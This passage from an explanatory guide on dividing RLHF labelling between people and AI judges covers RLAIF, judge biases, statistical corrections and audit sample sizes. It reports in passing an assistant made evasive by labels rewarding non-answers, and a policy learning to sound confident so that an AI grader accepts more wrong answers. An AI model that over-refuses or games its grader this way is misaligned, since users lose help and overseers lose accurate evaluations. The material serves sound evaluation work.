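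| Refusals, format and company policy | Rules, tested on a few hundred graded responses | Cases that the policy's authors never considered |
| Expert questions that each need different facts | A rubric per prompt, made from an expert's answer | Padded answers that miss the main point |
| One narrow task repeated many times | One shared rubric from about 100 graded examples | Gaming of a fixed list |
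| Grading many documents on one topic | Programs, with 4 to 16 human labels | Relevant text in unexpected words |

For the everyday assistant, most of the 20,000 judgments should remain comparisons, because people can recognise a good answer to an ordinary question more easily than they can define one. Refusals are the exception and should be marked against written rules. Marking 500 responses this way, at seven minutes each, takes 58 hours and costs about as much as 500 comparisons, which the developer can take from the 6,600 left over after the trial of active learning.

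The tax assistant's developer has $27,400 left after having accountants check 450 disputed answers. If an accountant needs 15 minutes to grade an answer and explain the grade, grading 100 answers costs $3,000. That is enough to try a shared rubric for one narrow job, such as deciding who qualifies for a deduction. For another $2,800, accountants who haven't seen the rubric can make 200 comparisons between the trained model and the starting one. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a reversal as large as the one Mahmoud and colleagues found would be obvious.

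The remaining $21,600 buys about 1,540 comparisons or, at half an hour each, 360 reference answers, which a language model can turn into rubrics. Those 360 answers are about a tenth of the number of prompts Gunjal and colleagues trained on, and probably too few to cover tax law in general. It makes sense to buy reference answers for the few dozen questions customers ask most often and spend the rest on comparisons across a wider range of questions.

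## Deciding which judgments an AI judge can make

Most of the everyday assistant's 20,000 judgments are still comparisons. A comparison costs $2 from a person and less than a cent from a leading language model, so the developer could buy at least 200 AI comparisons for the price of one human comparison. An *AI judge* is a language model that gives the comparison or score a person would otherwise give. Training on its answers is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

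The rest of the process is the same as in RLHF. In the statistical terms of Liu and colleagues, RLAIF replaces the probability that a person prefers A to B with the probability that the AI does. How worthwhile this is depends on how much the two probabilities differ, which varies a lot by type of item.

### How an AI judge replaces a person

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harmfulness. The model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewrites. Then came the comparisons:

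1. The researchers wrote 16 principles. One asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
2. The policy wrote two responses to a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour.
3. The judge received the conversation, one principle drawn at random, a few worked examples and the two responses, labelled A and B.
4. The researchers read off the probabilities the judge gave to "A" and "B" as its next word. If these came to 0.8 and 0.2, that became the training target for the pair.
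5. A reward model trained on these targets together with human comparisons of helpfulness.

Training on the judge's probabilities worked much better than training only on its choices. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities came out close to 0% or 100% and the policy learned to give extreme responses, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

The AI judge made 182,831 comparisons, which would cost about $366,000 from people at $2 each. People still did a great deal of the work, however:

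| Human contribution | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Principles | 16 |
| Comparisons of helpfulness | 135,296 |
| Prompts designed to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 |
| Comparisons to test the trained models | 18,409 |

Testing alone took almost as many comparisons as the whole budget of 20,000.

In those tests, crowdworkers found the AI-trained assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels. This doesn't show that AI is a better judge of harm, because the human training labels followed out-of-date instructions. The workers who supplied them simply picked the less harmful response, which was often an evasive "I can't answer that", while the testers were told to prefer a response that engaged with the question.

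As with OpenAI's rules for refusals, though, written principles are quicker to fix than human labels. After too much training, the assistant began telling hostile users "you are valid, valued, and cared for", and rewording the principles seemed to help.

### A direct comparison with human labels

At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained policies on human labels and on AI labels for the same datasets. Their judge, a large PaLM 2 model, saw each pair in both orders, and they averaged the two results because language models tend to favour one position. Human raters then assessed the policies:

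| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries: win rate against the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies: win rate against the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model accuracy, summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model accuracy, helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Reward model accuracy, harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |
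| Estimated cost per label | $0.67 | $0.06 |

The differences in win rate were too small to be statistically significant, and raters who saw both policies' outputs side by side liked them equally. This is surprising because the reward models' accuracy on helpfulness differed by eight points, which corresponds to a 256-fold difference in the amount of data by the rule of one point per doubling. A likely reason is that the test choices came from the same source as the human training labels, which gave the human-trained reward model an advantage in predicting them that had little to do with writing better replies. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore a poor way to choose between human and AI labels, and comparing the resulting policies is more reliable.

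The AI judge agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, while people agree with each other on 73% to 77%. This comparison favors the judge, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident. The judge's size also mattered, and the smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people only 62.7% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model by having the judge score every response from 1 to 10 during training. Raters preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time over one trained with a reward model built from the same small judge's labels. Direct scoring avoids the problem of a reward model becoming less accurate as the policy's responses drift away from those it was trained on. But the judge has to read every response, which takes more computation.

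Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that as of 2026 many new RLHF projects skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Nobody outside the leading labs knows how those labs divide the work between people and AI for their latest models. Lambert finds that human effort outside comparisons now goes mainly into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do.

### Why more AI labels do not remove a bias

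Suppose a developer wants to know whether users prefer short or long answers to how-to questions, and that 55% of them would pick the short one. An AI judge that favours length picks the short answer only 45% of the time. Its *bias* is 10 percentage points. Any estimate also has *variance*, the random scatter that comes from using a limited number of labels. With n independent comparisons, the typical error is

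√(bias² + 0.25/n)

where 0.25/n is the variance of a share close to one half. If people's answers are unbiased, the errors in percentage points are:

| Comparisons | People | AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

More AI labels reduce variance but not bias, because the judge makes the same mistake on every item of this type. Here 25 human comparisons, which cost $50, are as accurate as an unlimited number of AI ones. In general, matching unlimited AI labels takes 0.25/bias² human comparisons, which is 100 for a bias of 5 points and 2,500 for a bias of 1 point.

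In this example the judge also gets the direction of users' length preference wrong. A reward model trained on its labels learns to score long answers higher, and the policy then writes longer ones. The random label swaps that Shen and colleagues tested did much less damage because most labels were still correct.

But a reward model has to learn many such preferences. If the 20,000 human comparisons are divided evenly among 100 preferences, each gets 200, and the typical error is 3.5 points. With enough labels, an AI judge with a bias of 2 points would be more accurate than the human comparisons, while one with a bias of 10 points would be much less accurate. So it makes sense to choose between people and AI separately for each type of item.

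Asking the same judge several times doesn't help with bias either. Lee and colleagues averaged 16 answers per pair, each with its own written reasoning. The averaged answers agreed with people 73% to 76% of the time, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. Using 4 answers instead of 16 changed agreement by at most 0.4 percentage points. A single answer without randomness agreed with people more often, at 78%.

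A developer can easily cancel an AI judge's preference for the first position by showing it each pair of responses in both orders. A preference for longer responses is harder to remove, but the developer can measure it. A preference for text from related models is harder to detect.

### Judges that favour related models

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its own writing. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

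Their score measures how far each judge rates its own student above the average of the two judges' ratings. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate over Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. The results, averaged over two benchmarks, were:

| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
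| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A difference of this size could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models. The effect was strongest on subjective questions and in the smallest student models, and it grew with the share of training data that came from the related model.

The last row is only partly reassuring, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may both have judged fairly or may have had the same preferences. The score can't distinguish these cases because it compares the judges with each other and not with people. Adding a second judge from another company is a sensible precaution, but its agreement with the first is weak evidence that either is right. The tested models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may well differ for current ones.

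### Human labels have shared errors too

The calculation above assumed that people's answers were unbiased, which is often false. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, consistently rewarded an assistant's non-answers because their instructions led them to, and tens of thousands of labels only reinforced its evasiveness. Lambert lists other common biases in human preference data, including a liking for long answers, flattery and whichever response starts better.

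Having several people label each item doesn't necessarily solve this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment on labelling rare events, in which individual workers' biases carried over into the combined labels. Asking workers for probabilities and correcting these using items with known answers helped. Image classifiers trained on the corrected labels detected rare events better.

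The comparison should therefore include the bias of human judgments as well. If generalists' judgments of tax answers are biased by 15 points and those of an AI judge with a search engine by 5, the AI judge is the better choice regardless of what each costs.

This reply to the substitution argument works best when a question has a right answer that both people and AI can get wrong. It is much weaker for matters of taste. If the aim is to write in a tone that users like, their opinions determine the right answer, so a representative sample of users has no bias, though a small group of contractors still might.

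### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

The simplest way to combine human and AI labels is to put them all into one dataset, but this works badly. In the how-to example, with 19,000 AI comparisons and 1,000 human ones, 45.5% of the combined labels favour short answers. The human labels are 5% of the total, so they remove 5% of the bias. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that such mixing generally doesn't correct the bias and may reinforce it. When Lee and colleagues combined human and AI labels for summaries, the result was no better than with human labels alone.

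Xia and colleagues propose having the AI judge also label the pairs that people have labelled. If the judge picks the short answer in 45% of these and people pick it in 55%, the developer adds 10 points to the judge's figure everywhere. The training version does the same with the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises:

corrected loss = loss on all the AI labels − (loss with AI labels on the human-labelled pairs − loss with human labels on the same pairs)

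The method also reweights the human-labelled pairs if their responses came from a different model. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, it performed nearly as well as training only on human labels.

The correction saves the most human labels when the judge already agrees with people on most pairs. In the simple version with a single share, the variance of the correction is (d − bias²)/n, where d is the rate of disagreement and n is the number of human labels. If the judge and people disagree on 25% of pairs and the bias is 10 points, the variance is 0.24/n. Using the human labels alone gives 0.25/n, so the AI labels save almost no human labels. If they disagree on only 10% of pairs and the bias is the same, the variance is 0.09/n, and the developer needs a little over a third as many human labels. Giving the AI labels only partial weight does somewhat better.

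### Using human labels to guide AI labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the most detailed public example of a mixed scheme. The company Skywork AI gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and used people and AI judges to decide which of the existing labels to trust. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, the team repeated this loop eight times:

1. Language models write notes on each pair, including what type of task it is, how subjective it is and what a good response should contain.
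2. People check some of the pairs with the help of these notes, search engines and AI tools, but make the final decision themselves. Their answers form the *gold* set.
3. A reward model trains on AI-labelled pairs, and the team tests it on the gold set.
4. For each gold pair, the system looks for similar unchecked pairs. It takes eight if the reward model chose wrongly. If the model chose correctly with probability p, it takes 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a shaky 60% leads to four more pairs and a confident 95% to only one.
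5. Several AI judges label the new pairs. Their prompts include similar gold pairs with the human answers, and the system combines the judges' votes.

The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, the team kept the label. Otherwise, AI judges chose the label, again with gold pairs as examples. The team also trained another reward model only on human-verified pairs and checked the labels against its choices. About 26 million pairs remained.

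The paper reports under 500,000 human-verified pairs. The actual number is probably much lower, because the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 each, these labels cost between $8,000 and $82,000. Each label helped sort over 200 pairs, and the total cost was not far from the $40,000 budget.

The team also measured how much people contributed. In the first round, filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Putting similar human-labelled examples in the AI judges' prompts added 0.9 points.

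A separate experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with:

| What annotators could use | Gain over the starting reward model |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 points |
| The same, plus the AI-written notes | 1.1 points |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI tools | 3.2 points |

Most of the gain came from people who could look things up, while people who only read the two responses, as in an ordinary comparison, added little.

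More data didn't help either unless it was checked. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement. A reward model trained on all the public datasets together scored 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 scored by a model trained on the best single dataset. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only about 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

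The team then compared several ways of labelling with the gold labels:

| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

These numbers are biased towards the mixed methods because people used AI tools to make the gold labels. The gap between people and AI judges is still informative, at 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones.

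Stronger judges have probably closed much of the gap on objective questions since then. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult pairs with a correct answer, GPT-4o scored 59.8% and o3-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 86.2% at its highest setting. The Skywork team couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models on all its data, so the gain of 0.1 points is weak evidence of what a judge from late 2026 could do alone. There is no similar evidence that judges have caught up on matters of taste.

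### Sending only the hard items to people

A developer can also let an AI judge label everything and ask people only about the labels that look wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, finds these labels by training a reward model on the AI judge's labels and then checking how well its scores match each one. A reward model learns the most common patterns first. When a label contradicts those patterns, the model scores the response the judge preferred only slightly above the other, or even below it, despite having trained on that label.

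Sorting the pairs by this gap gives a list with mostly correct labels at the top and mostly wrong ones at the bottom. The method then treats different parts of the list differently:

- It keeps the labels at the top.
- It reverses the labels at the very bottom, where the reward model strongly disagrees, without asking anyone.
- People label the pairs just above those.
- It leaves out part of the doubtful middle for now.

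A new reward model trains on the resulting labels, with each human label repeated four times, and the process starts again. The researchers ran this process on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest.

On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, labels from GPT-4o alone gave an accuracy of 74.7%. Human labels for 6% of the dataset raised this to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the dataset raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs, so 6% is about 9,700 human labels. The method worked on about a quarter of the dataset, and humans labeled roughly a quarter of the pairs in that part. Much of the reduction in human labeling thus comes from leaving the other three quarters of the dataset to the final reward model.

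Policies trained on the resulting labels did well too, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge:

| Labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

However, the study's "human" answers came from existing datasets, and the researchers had changed many of them. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summaries. They reasoned that the original labels contain many mistakes, and policies trained on the reversed labels did win more often. But reversing the labels also removed most of the disagreement that makes real human choices hard to predict. The simulated person's answers are therefore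 easy for a reward model to learn, so accuracy close to 90% is unrealistic for real annotators. The figure of 6% to 7% is best read as an optimistic estimate.

The comparisons within the study are more useful for planning. With no human labels, five rounds of self-correction left accuracy on HH-RLHF at about 76%. Adding human labels without repeating the process or omitting doubtful pairs also gave about 76%, while doing all three gave 88%. This fits the warning about simple mixing, because a few human labels have little effect in a large AI-labelled dataset unless they are given more weight. Labelling in several rounds beat labelling all at once by up to 4.2 points, but two large batches may be enough.

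Any method that sends only doubtful labels to people can miss an AI judge's consistent errors. If the judge consistently prefers long answers, the reward model learns this as a common pattern, and the affected pairs end up at the top of the list, where labels look safe. Xu and colleagues do ask people about some of the top pairs, but these make up less than 0.1% of the dataset. A developer who uses this method needs to check a larger random sample of the labels that look safe.

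When a wrong label would have serious consequences, a developer may want a guarantee that few labels are wrong. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) offers a method for combining expert labels with AI predictions so that, with high probability, the dataset's overall error rate is small.

### Which comparisons to keep for people

For the two assistants, this evidence suggests the following division:

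| Type of item | Who should judge it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, code and facts that a search can confirm | AI judge with tools | There is a right answer, and stronger judges find it more often |
| Refusals under a written rule | AI judge, after a test on human-marked examples | The developer can correct the rule and label again |
| Tone, humour and level of detail | People who resemble the users | The users' taste is the target |
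| Pairs on which two unrelated judges disagree | People | At least one judge is wrong |
| Pairs whose verdict changes with the order | People, or nobody if the responses are equally good | The judge has no stable preference |
| Responses from a model related to the judge | People or an unrelated judge | The judge may favour its own style |
| Advice that needs professional knowledge | Experts with search and AI tools | Both generalists and AI judges can miss the same errors |

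The everyday assistant's developer still has 6,100 comparisons to assign after the trial of active learning and the marking of refusals. Two unrelated AI judges could label 30,000 new pairs in both orders. That takes 120,000 calls at a cent or less, so it costs at most $1,200, the price of 600 human comparisons. The other 5,500 could go to:

- 3,000 pairs on which the judges disagree
- 1,500 pairs about tone and other matters of taste
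- 1,000 random pairs on which the judges agree, to look for errors they have in common (how many such checks a developer needs is a separate calculation)

If the judges disagree on a fifth of the 30,000 pairs, people can settle only half of the 6,000 disputed pairs. The developer should drop the other half instead of guessing their labels. The developer should also give the human labels more weight in training. Repeating them four times, as Xu and colleagues did, is a reasonable start.

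The 24,000 agreed pairs would more than double the training data, which would add about one point of accuracy at best. The bigger benefit is that whenever the policy changes, the AI judges can label 30,000 of its new responses for another $1,200, whereas people would charge $60,000. If people were the only judges, the price of comparisons would probably determine how often the developer could refresh the reward model, but at the AI judges' price it is mostly no longer a reason to keep an outdated one.

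The tax assistant's developer has more to lose from a biased judge. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, and tax advice is similar enough to call for the same caution. An AI judge with a search engine can check income limits and form numbers, leaving the accountants to decide who qualifies and whether an answer omits something important.

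The accountants should also have search and AI tools, since the Skywork annotators were far more useful with them. Each comparison already costs $14, so even a dollar of AI research per pair would add little. It would be wise for the accountants to record their own choice before they see the AI judge's verdict, because if they simply accept it, the developer pays expert prices for labels that repeat the judge's mistakes.

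## Deciding how many human labels to keep for checking AI judges

A developer who leaves most judgments to AI still needs some human labels to find out how far to trust the results. Suppose an AI judge marks 10,000 tax answers as correct or incorrect, and accountants would call 60% of them correct. Two numbers describe the judge's reliability:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct, here 90%.
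- *Specificity* is the share of incorrect answers that the judge marks incorrect, here 80%.

The judge passes 5,400 of the 6,000 correct answers and 800 of the 4,000 incorrect ones, so its raw score is 62%, two points above the true rate of 60%. The size and direction of the bias depend on the true rate. If 30% of the answers were correct, the same judge would pass 41%, and if 90% were correct, it would pass 83%. A real improvement of 10 points raises the raw score by only 7.

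An AI judge can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and passes any answer that matches its own. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 others, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 10 others. When a model and the judge are both wrong, they must give the same answer, because only two are possible, so the judge passes it. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B scores 90, although their true scores are 85 and 90. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when the models are right on every question the judge gets right, and on some others. With real models, labels from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scrambled the order of the top ten models of July 2024 but didn't fully reverse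 it.

### Correcting the raw score

If the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, a formula from 1978, first used for medical screening tests, recovers the true rate θ:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this gives (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42/0.7 = 0.60.

In practice the developer has to estimate both rates from answers that people have also marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected score is

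[R(1 − R)/N + θ² × S₁(1 − S₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × S₀(1 − S₀)/m₀] / (S₁ + S₀ − 1)²

where R is the observed rate over N AI verdicts, S₁ is the sensitivity, S₀ is the specificity, and people marked m₁ answers correct and m₀ incorrect. The denominator matters a lot. A judge with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity is barely better than a coin, so the formula divides by 0.2 and makes every error five times as large.

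Suppose accountants mark 200 answers, 120 as correct and 80 as incorrect. The standard error of the corrected score is then 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. A developer who treated the two rates as known would report a standard error of 0.7 points, which is far too small.

But 200 marks from accountants alone would have a standard error of 3.5 points, so the 10,000 AI verdicts have added nothing. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the corrected score beats human labels alone. A judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal needs at least 85% on both, and more if the true rate is far from 50%. On public comparisons from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

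They also calculate that about 200 labels can narrow the interval to less than ten points when the observed rate is 30%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 70%. This case needs unusually few labels because the corrected score is zero and the interval can't extend below it. In the tax example, a ten-point interval takes about 370 labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

The 1978 formula uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors, and ignores what they show directly about the share of correct answers. *Prediction-powered inference*, a method from 2023, uses both:

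1. The AI judge marks 10,000 random answers and passes 62%.
2. Accountants mark another 200 random answers from the same source and pass 63%.
3. The AI judge marks those 200 as well and passes 66%. This is more than 62%, so the 200 answers were probably a little better than average.
4. The developer lowers the accountants' figure to allow for this.

In symbols,

estimate = human average + λ × (AI average on the 10,000 − AI average on the 200)

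With λ = 1, the estimate is 63 − 4 = 59%. The how-to example also used λ = 1 when it added ten points to the AI judge's figure. With λ = 0, the developer ignores the judge. The best λ is in between and depends on how closely the AI and human marks correlate. For this judge, the best λ is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 60%.

The standard error falls to 2.5 points, about what 400 accountants' marks would give on their own. With unlimited AI verdicts, the best λ multiplies the value of each human label by

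1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI marks. In the tax example ρ² is almost exactly 0.5, so the gain is 2.

Developers usually report the agreement rate, but it is a poor guide to this gain. Suppose 90% of answers are correct and a judge passes a random 90% without reading them. It agrees with people 82% of the time, and its average score is exactly right. But ρ is zero, so its verdicts save no human labels.

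### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best λ. They also show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. In that case, even unlimited AI verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

**No unbiased method does better than prediction-powered inference.** The true rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are all unknown, but AI verdicts on unlabelled answers provide only one number, the share that the judge passes. A share of 62% fits the judge in the tax example, but it also fits a perfect judge and a true rate of 62%. Telling these cases apart requires human labels. The Cramér-Rao bound, a standard result, then gives a minimum variance for any unbiased estimate, which equals the variance of prediction-powered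 inference.

The limit of two comes from the combination of error rates that gives the highest correlation the assumption allows. In that case the judge is exactly as accurate as the model and never passes a wrong answer. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right. The judge also makes 10 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct answers. It therefore rejects 20 answers, half of which are wrong, and the 80 it passes are all correct.

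Without the judge, the variance of a single mark is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, only the marks on the fifth of answers it rejects are uncertain, so the average variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The gain is 0.09/0.05 = 1.8. In this case the gain is always twice the model's accuracy, so it approaches 2 only as the accuracy approaches 100%. If the judge is right only on questions the model also gets right, the gain is at most 1.125.

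The theorem assumes that people label a random sample, that marks are yes or no, and that the developer knows nothing about the judge's error rates beforehand. For prediction-powered inference, a similar limit holds when the judge gives probabilities. The theorem also makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as writing one, since it compares the judge's accuracy with the model's.

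In tests on the same multiple-choice benchmark, the best possible gain stayed below 2 except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers on MT-Bench, the best possible gain came close to 2 in some cases but never passed it.

### When a judge can beat the limit

The limit does not apply to a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the gain is at most 2/ε. That is up to 4 for a judge that makes half as many mistakes and up to 20 for one that makes a tenth as many. The gain will be smaller if the judge's mistakes fall in the wrong places.

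This could well apply to a small company's assistant, because a leading model from another company may be much better at the same questions. Checking an answer can also be easier than writing one. A judge with a search engine can confirm an income threshold even if it couldn't have written the whole answer. The limit is a more serious problem for a laboratory evaluating its best new model, since no stronger judge exists.

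For matters of taste, disagreement between people also limits how much an AI judge can help. Suppose two people agree on 75% of comparisons and the win rate is near 50%. Then even a judge that knows exactly what share of people prefer each response can't predict half of the variance in a single person's choices. At best, adding a judge is therefore as useful as doubling the number of human labels.

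Another way past the limit is to accept a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then finds the most likely true rate while keeping both error rates within those ranges. This prevents a few unusual labels from producing implausible estimates of the judge's error rates. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Applying it separately to groups of answers sorted by the judge's confidence lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

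### Setting the number

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same idea into a planning formula. The developer first works out n*, the number of human labels that the evaluation would need without an AI judge. If the judge rates N items in total, including those that people label, the number of human labels needed is

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − ρ²)]

For n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, 2,000 AI ratings reduce the number of human labels needed to 65. A developer who can afford 100 human labels needs only 400 AI ratings. The number of human labels needed can't fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, no matter how many AI ratings there are.

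The developer has to estimate ρ² from a pilot, and a small pilot can easily overestimate it. If the developer plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, the 65 labels are as informative as about 126 labels instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

Moving human labels to the kinds of item on which the judge is weakest can also help. In one of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.8 for half the items and 0.3 for the other half. The best split has people label 33 items from the easy half and 61 from the hard half, while a badly chosen split needs 195 labels for the same precision. But compared with labelling the same share of each group, the best split saves at most about 13% in Kim's calculations, and often only 2%. Equal shares are a reasonable default when the developer doesn't know where the judge is weak.

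Some evaluations only have to show that failures are rarer than a set limit. For these, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that controls the chance of approving an unsafe model. Suppose the limit is 25% and the judge flags 90% of failures and 20% of good answers. A model exactly at the limit would have 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 37.5% of its answers flagged, so a model passes only if its flagged share is clearly below 37.5%.

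How far below depends mostly on the human labels. With 10,000 AI verdicts and known error rates, a flagged share under 36.7% would be enough to pass at the usual 5% risk. If the error rates are estimated from 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, the share must be under 31.2%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 16%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from estimating the rates the "Oracle Gap". On the 100 human labels alone, a model would pass with 17 or fewer failures, so adding this judge makes the test slightly harder to pass.

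### Choosing which items to label

These methods need a random sample, or at least one with known chances of selection. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, give up that guarantee to get a smaller typical error. Their aim is to estimate how closely a judge's scores follow people's, which helps a developer decide whether to use the judge at all. The method has four steps:

1. The judge and several other AI models score every item.
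2. The developer calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models across the whole pool.
3. A program draws 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to label, and keeps the one whose agreement between models is closest to that of the pool.
4. People label that subset, and the developer calculates how well the judge agrees with them.

Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, this method reduced estimation error by an average of 18.7% compared with random selection, which is equivalent to needing 32.5% fewer human labels for the same accuracy. In a medical example with expert annotators, it saved $1,041.67.

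The method works if subsets with typical agreement between models also have typical agreement with people. If all the models share a blind spot, step 3 can't account for it. A sensible compromise is to use Metric Match to choose between candidate judges and a random sample to report a failure rate or win rate.

### Auditing with 1,000 comparisons

The everyday assistant's developer has 1,000 of the 20,000 comparisons reserved for checking AI labels. For a rate near 50%, such as the win rate between two similar policies, 1,000 human comparisons have a standard error of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points. Adding many AI verdicts improves on this as follows, if the judge errs equally often in both directions:

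| Judge's agreement with people | Value of each human label | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI judge | 1.0 | 1.6 points |
| 75% | 1.3 | 1.4 points |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.3 points |
| 85% | 2.0 | 1.1 points |
| 90% | 2.8 | 0.9 points |

Doubling the value of the labels therefore reduces the error to about 1.1 points, but this requires a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time. That judge is better than the theorem assumes, because at a win rate of 50% the theorem's condition covers only a judge that agrees with people half the time, which is useless. For everyday conversation, where people often agree with each other on only about three comparisons in four, an error of 1.4 points is more realistic.

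The developer doesn't need very many AI verdicts either. At 75% agreement, 5,000 AI-labelled pairs reduce the human comparisons needed from 1,000 to 790, which saves $420. Labelling those pairs in both orders costs at most $100. Adding 25,000 more pairs would cost up to another $500 and save only another 33 human comparisons, or $66, so they are worth using only if the developer already has them.

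To look for errors that two AI judges share, the developer might check how often the judges and people each pick the longer response on the same 1,000 pairs. If the judges and people disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the difference between their rates has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a shared bias of 4 points would probably show. If the developer splits the pairs evenly among ten types of prompt, each type gets 100 pairs and the standard error rises to 5 points. Only a bias of about 10 points or more would show, so it's better to focus on the two or three types that matter most.

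The tax assistant's developer cares more about rare, serious mistakes. The most dangerous are those the AI judge misses, so accountants should check a random sample of the answers it has passed. If they find no serious mistakes in 300 answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate among passed answers is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of 300 clean answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If they find three, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 2.6%. At $14 each, the 300 checks cost $4,200.

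### When to repeat the check

Training a policy against an AI judge can change the judge's error rates even if nobody changes the judge, because the policy produces more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts. This happened with the cheap grader of medical answers that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. Suppose the true share of correct tax answers stays at 60%, but the policy learns to sound more confident and the judge's specificity falls from 80% to 60%. The raw score rises from 62% to 70%. A correction that uses the old error rates gives 71%, so the developer wrongly concludes that the policy improved by 11 points.

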